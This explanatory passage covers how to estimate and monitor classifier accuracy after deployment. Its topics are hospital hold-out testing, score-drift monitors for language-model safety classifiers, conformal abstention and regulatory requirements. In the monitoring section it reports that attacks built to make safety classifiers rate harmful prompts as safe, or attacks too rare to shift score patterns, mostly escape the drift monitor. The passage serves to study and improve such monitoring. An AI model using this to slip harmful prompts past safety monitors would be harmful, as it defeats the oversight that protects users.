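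Baek and colleagues found that the two lines matched for neural networks but not for older kinds of classifier. The method also depends on the networks making different mistakes. Many developers now lightly adapt copies of one large pretrained model, and these copies tend to repeat each other's errors. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) reports that such copies can agree on changed data almost as often as on the original data, which makes the predicted accuracy too high. Shuffling the training data or giving each copy a different part of it didn't solve this, but starting each copy's final layer from different random values did. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the different starting values cut the average relative error in predicted accuracy from about 36% to 15%.

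Both methods can detect a fall in accuracy from 99% to 80%, but they cannot distinguish 99.0% from 99.9% because their typical errors are larger than that difference. Labelling a modest random sample is often better. With 400 labelled cases, a hospital can measure an accuracy of around 90% to within about three points, without any assumption about the shift. By the rule of three, 300 cases without a mistake would put the error rate below 1%. The label-free methods are most useful when a developer has many candidate sites or models and needs to decide where to spend the labelling budget.

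### Holding out a whole hospital

A developer with labelled data from several hospitals can simulate using the classifier at a new one by leaving each hospital out of training in turn and testing on it, as Fomin did with datasets of prompts. A random split only measures how well the classifier handles new patients at hospitals included in its training data.

Which performance estimate is fairer depends on where the classifier will be used. If a hospital trains a program on its own records and will use it only on its own future patients, a random split by patient matches that use better than holding out a whole hospital, which would give too pessimistic an estimate. A split by date is closer still because it includes changes over time. If a company plans to sell the program to hospitals that supplied no training data, a random split gives too optimistic an estimate, because the program can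 learn quirks of each scanner that also appear in the test set.

Test data has to differ from training data in the same way that data in use will. Li and colleagues used 88 brain scans from one scanner for training and calibration, and 565 scans from 12 other scanners only for testing. For skin lesions, they used one collection for training and calibration, and tested on seven others from different institutions.

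A forecast for new hospitals depends on the number of hospitals tested, so a large number of patients can give a false sense of precision. If a classifier passes at all four hospitals in such a test, and the hospitals were drawn at random, the result is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with failure at about half of all hospitals. Ruling out failure at more than one hospital in 20 would take 59 successes in a row, however many patients each hospital contributed. The individual results also matter more than their average. Scores of 96%, 95%, 95% and 70% average 89%, but none of the four hospitals scored near that.

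Testing a program on hospitals left out of its training can't reveal a shortcut that all the hospitals share, such as recognizing a collapsed lung by the chest tube used to treat it. If the developer adjusts the program after seeing the results, those hospitals become part of its development, so the final test needs another hospital.

### Watching for a change after release

Once a classifier is in use, labels often arrive late or never. A monitor can watch the classifier's scores instead. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a standard version on four classifiers that screen prompts for language models:

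1. Store the scores of the first 100 prompts as a reference.
2. Keep the scores of the latest 100 prompts, dropping the oldest whenever a new one arrives.
3. Compare the two sets with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. If 90% of the reference scores are below 0.2 but only 60% of the latest ones are, the gap at 0.2 is 30 points. The statistic is the largest such gap at any score.
4. Raise an alarm when the statistic exceeds a threshold, chosen by running the monitor on 50 streams of prompts in which nothing changes.

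Each test stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, such as paraphrased harmful requests, requests in Singlish (a form of English spoken in Singapore) or attacks from public databases. Leong ran 800 tests, half with a window of 100 prompts and half with 200. A detection counted only if the monitor raised its first alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream without a change.

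By this standard, the monitor succeeded in 694 tests, or 86.8%. With a window of 100, the alarm came an average of 39.7 prompts after the change. The monitor eventually raised an alarm in every changed stream, so the 106 failures were all false alarms, either before the change or in the matching stream. The delay depended on both the classifier and the kind of change. For paraphrased requests, it averaged 28 prompts with one small classifier and 86 with ShieldGemma, a larger one from Google.

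Depending on the classifier, 2% to 9.5% of unchanged streams triggered a false alarm. Even a 2% rate could be a nuisance at scale. A service that receives a million prompts a day would process the equivalent of 2,000 such streams and get roughly 40 false alarms a day.

When Leong mixed harmless prompts from five sources, including computer code and creative writing, one classifier's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the threshold on the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. A company therefore needs a representative sample of its own traffic to calibrate the threshold before it turns the monitor on.

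Leong warns that these results measure whether the monitor detects a change in scores, not whether it detects a loss of accuracy. The original prompts were harmless and most of the new ones were harmful, so even a perfect classifier would give the new prompts higher scores and set off the alarm. The software also mistakenly cut every prompt to 1,000 characters, which removed the harmful passage from 200 of the 300 prompts in one group. The monitor still detected a change in that group, although most of the remaining text was harmless.

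The monitor can also miss a change. In another test, Leong used 22 attacks designed to make a classifier rate harmful prompts as safe. The monitor missed the change in 38 of 40 runs because most of the scores looked like those of ordinary harmless prompts. Detection would have been difficult anyway with only 22 examples, but a successful attack of this kind removes the signal that the monitor uses.

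Attacks may also be too rare to change the overall pattern. In a simulation, the monitor reached a detection rate of 80% only when about 20% of prompts came from the new source. CUSUM, an older method that adds up small deviations over time, needed only 4%, but took about 930 prompts to raise the alarm. Its false-alarm rate on mixed traffic was close to 100% in one run and under 7% in another, and Leong did not resolve the difference. An alarm is best treated as a reason to label some recent cases.

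### Letting a classifier abstain

A classifier can also send doubtful cases to a person. Conformal prediction is a way of choosing which cases those are, with a guarantee that doesn't depend on how good the classifier is. Suppose a developer wants to keep the correct label in play for 99% of cases:

1. Take 999 labelled cases that the classifier did not train on. For each, subtract the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label from 1. A high result means the classifier found the correct label implausible.
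2. Sort the results from lowest to highest and take the 990th. Suppose it is 0.60.
3. For a new case, keep every label with a probability of at least 0.40.
4. If exactly one label remains, use it. Otherwise, abstain and ask a person.

If the classifier assigns probabilities of 97% to "harmless" and 3% to "dangerous", only "harmless" remains as a possible label, so the classifier's answer is used. If the probabilities are 55% and 45%, both labels remain and a person decides.

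The guarantee assumes that the new case comes from the same source as the other 999. Its result is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 99% chance of being among the lowest 990, in which case step 3 keeps the correct label.

This guarantee holds only on average across all cases. If 1% of cases are dangerous, the procedure could discard the correct label for every one of them and still meet a 99% target. A developer can fix this by calibrating on dangerous cases separately, but needs at least 99 of them to get a 99% guarantee. The error rate can also exceed 1% on the cases the classifier answers. If it abstains on half of all cases, up to 2% of its answers could be wrong.

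A shift removes the guarantee, because the new case no longer has an equal chance of taking any place in the ranking. Leong measured how often the correct label remained when the target was 90%:

| Classifier | Before the change | Public attack prompts | Paraphrased harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 82.5% | 39.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 79% | 36.5% |
| Llama Guard | 89% | 54% | 17.5% |
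| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 69% | 19% |

This test was harsh because all the calibration prompts were harmless and all the later ones counted as harmful. The developer would have had no guarantee for the later prompts even if their wording had been familiar. Calibrating on both kinds would probably have reduced the losses.

One possible fix is to give more weight to calibration prompts that resemble the new data. In Leong's tests, this barely helped most of the classifiers. The program that estimated the weights could separate calibration prompts from new ones perfectly, so it gave every calibration prompt the same minimum weight. Compressing each prompt's representation to 32 numbers before estimating the weights brought coverage on the public attack prompts back to 88.5% for Llama Guard and 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Leong did not measure how often the classifiers would then abstain, so the extra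 coverage may create much more work for people.

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies a related method to robots. Its monitor reads the activations of the model that controls the robot and is designed to raise an alarm before a task fails. Earlier monitors often had a guarantee only for false alarms, which a monitor can meet by never raising an alarm. Podolinsky and colleagues chose thresholds that met targets for both false alarms and early detection on labelled runs. On familiar tasks, both targets held every time the procedure certified a threshold. On tasks missing from the calibration data, the false-alarm target held in only 40% to 86% of those cases, depending on the setting, compared with 0% to 21% for competing methods.

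### What official bodies ask for

Regulators and standards bodies also ask for more than a test score, but they rarely say what score is high enough.

The National Academies' 2025 report on safety-critical machine learning sets out a research agenda and doesn't set a required error rate. It calls for closer ties between machine learning, which usually measures average performance, and safety engineering, which starts from the accidents a system could cause. The research it recommends includes work on better ways to recognize unfamiliar inputs, test for rare hazards and monitor systems after release.

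Under the US FDA's 2024 guidance on predetermined change control plans, the manufacturer of an AI medical device can describe future updates in its original application. The plan must list the intended changes, assess their risks and benefits, and explain how the manufacturer will collect data and retrain and test the device. After approval, the manufacturer can release an update without a new application if the update follows the plan and passes its tests. For example, the maker of an eye-disease classifier could specify in advance how it would test a second model of camera. The guidance doesn't set a minimum accuracy for all devices, but the FDA can agree on one for a particular device, as it did for IDx-DR.

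Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it throughout their lifetime. The Act doesn't specify what level is appropriate. The instructions for use must state how accurate the system is and how the provider measured its accuracy. Providers must also make the system as resilient as possible to errors and, if it keeps learning, limit the risk that its own outputs distort its later training.

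Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for systems in listed uses, such as hiring, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

Cars mostly fall under separate vehicle laws. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification from the International Organization for Standardization, covers AI in road vehicles. Manufacturers who follow it start from the hazards of the whole vehicle, work out what each AI component must do to control them, and support the safety case with evidence about the training data, the tests and performance on the road. The specification is not a law, and it doesn't set one acceptable error rate for all classifiers.

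A single performance target would not suit every use. A detector that misses a pedestrian in one video frame in five may be adequate if the car has many other chances to detect the person, while a cancer screen with the same miss rate might not be. But without a universal target, a manufacturer may choose both the target and the test. Manufacturers can avoid much of this problem by agreeing on the target with the regulator beforehand, as the IDx-DR researchers did.
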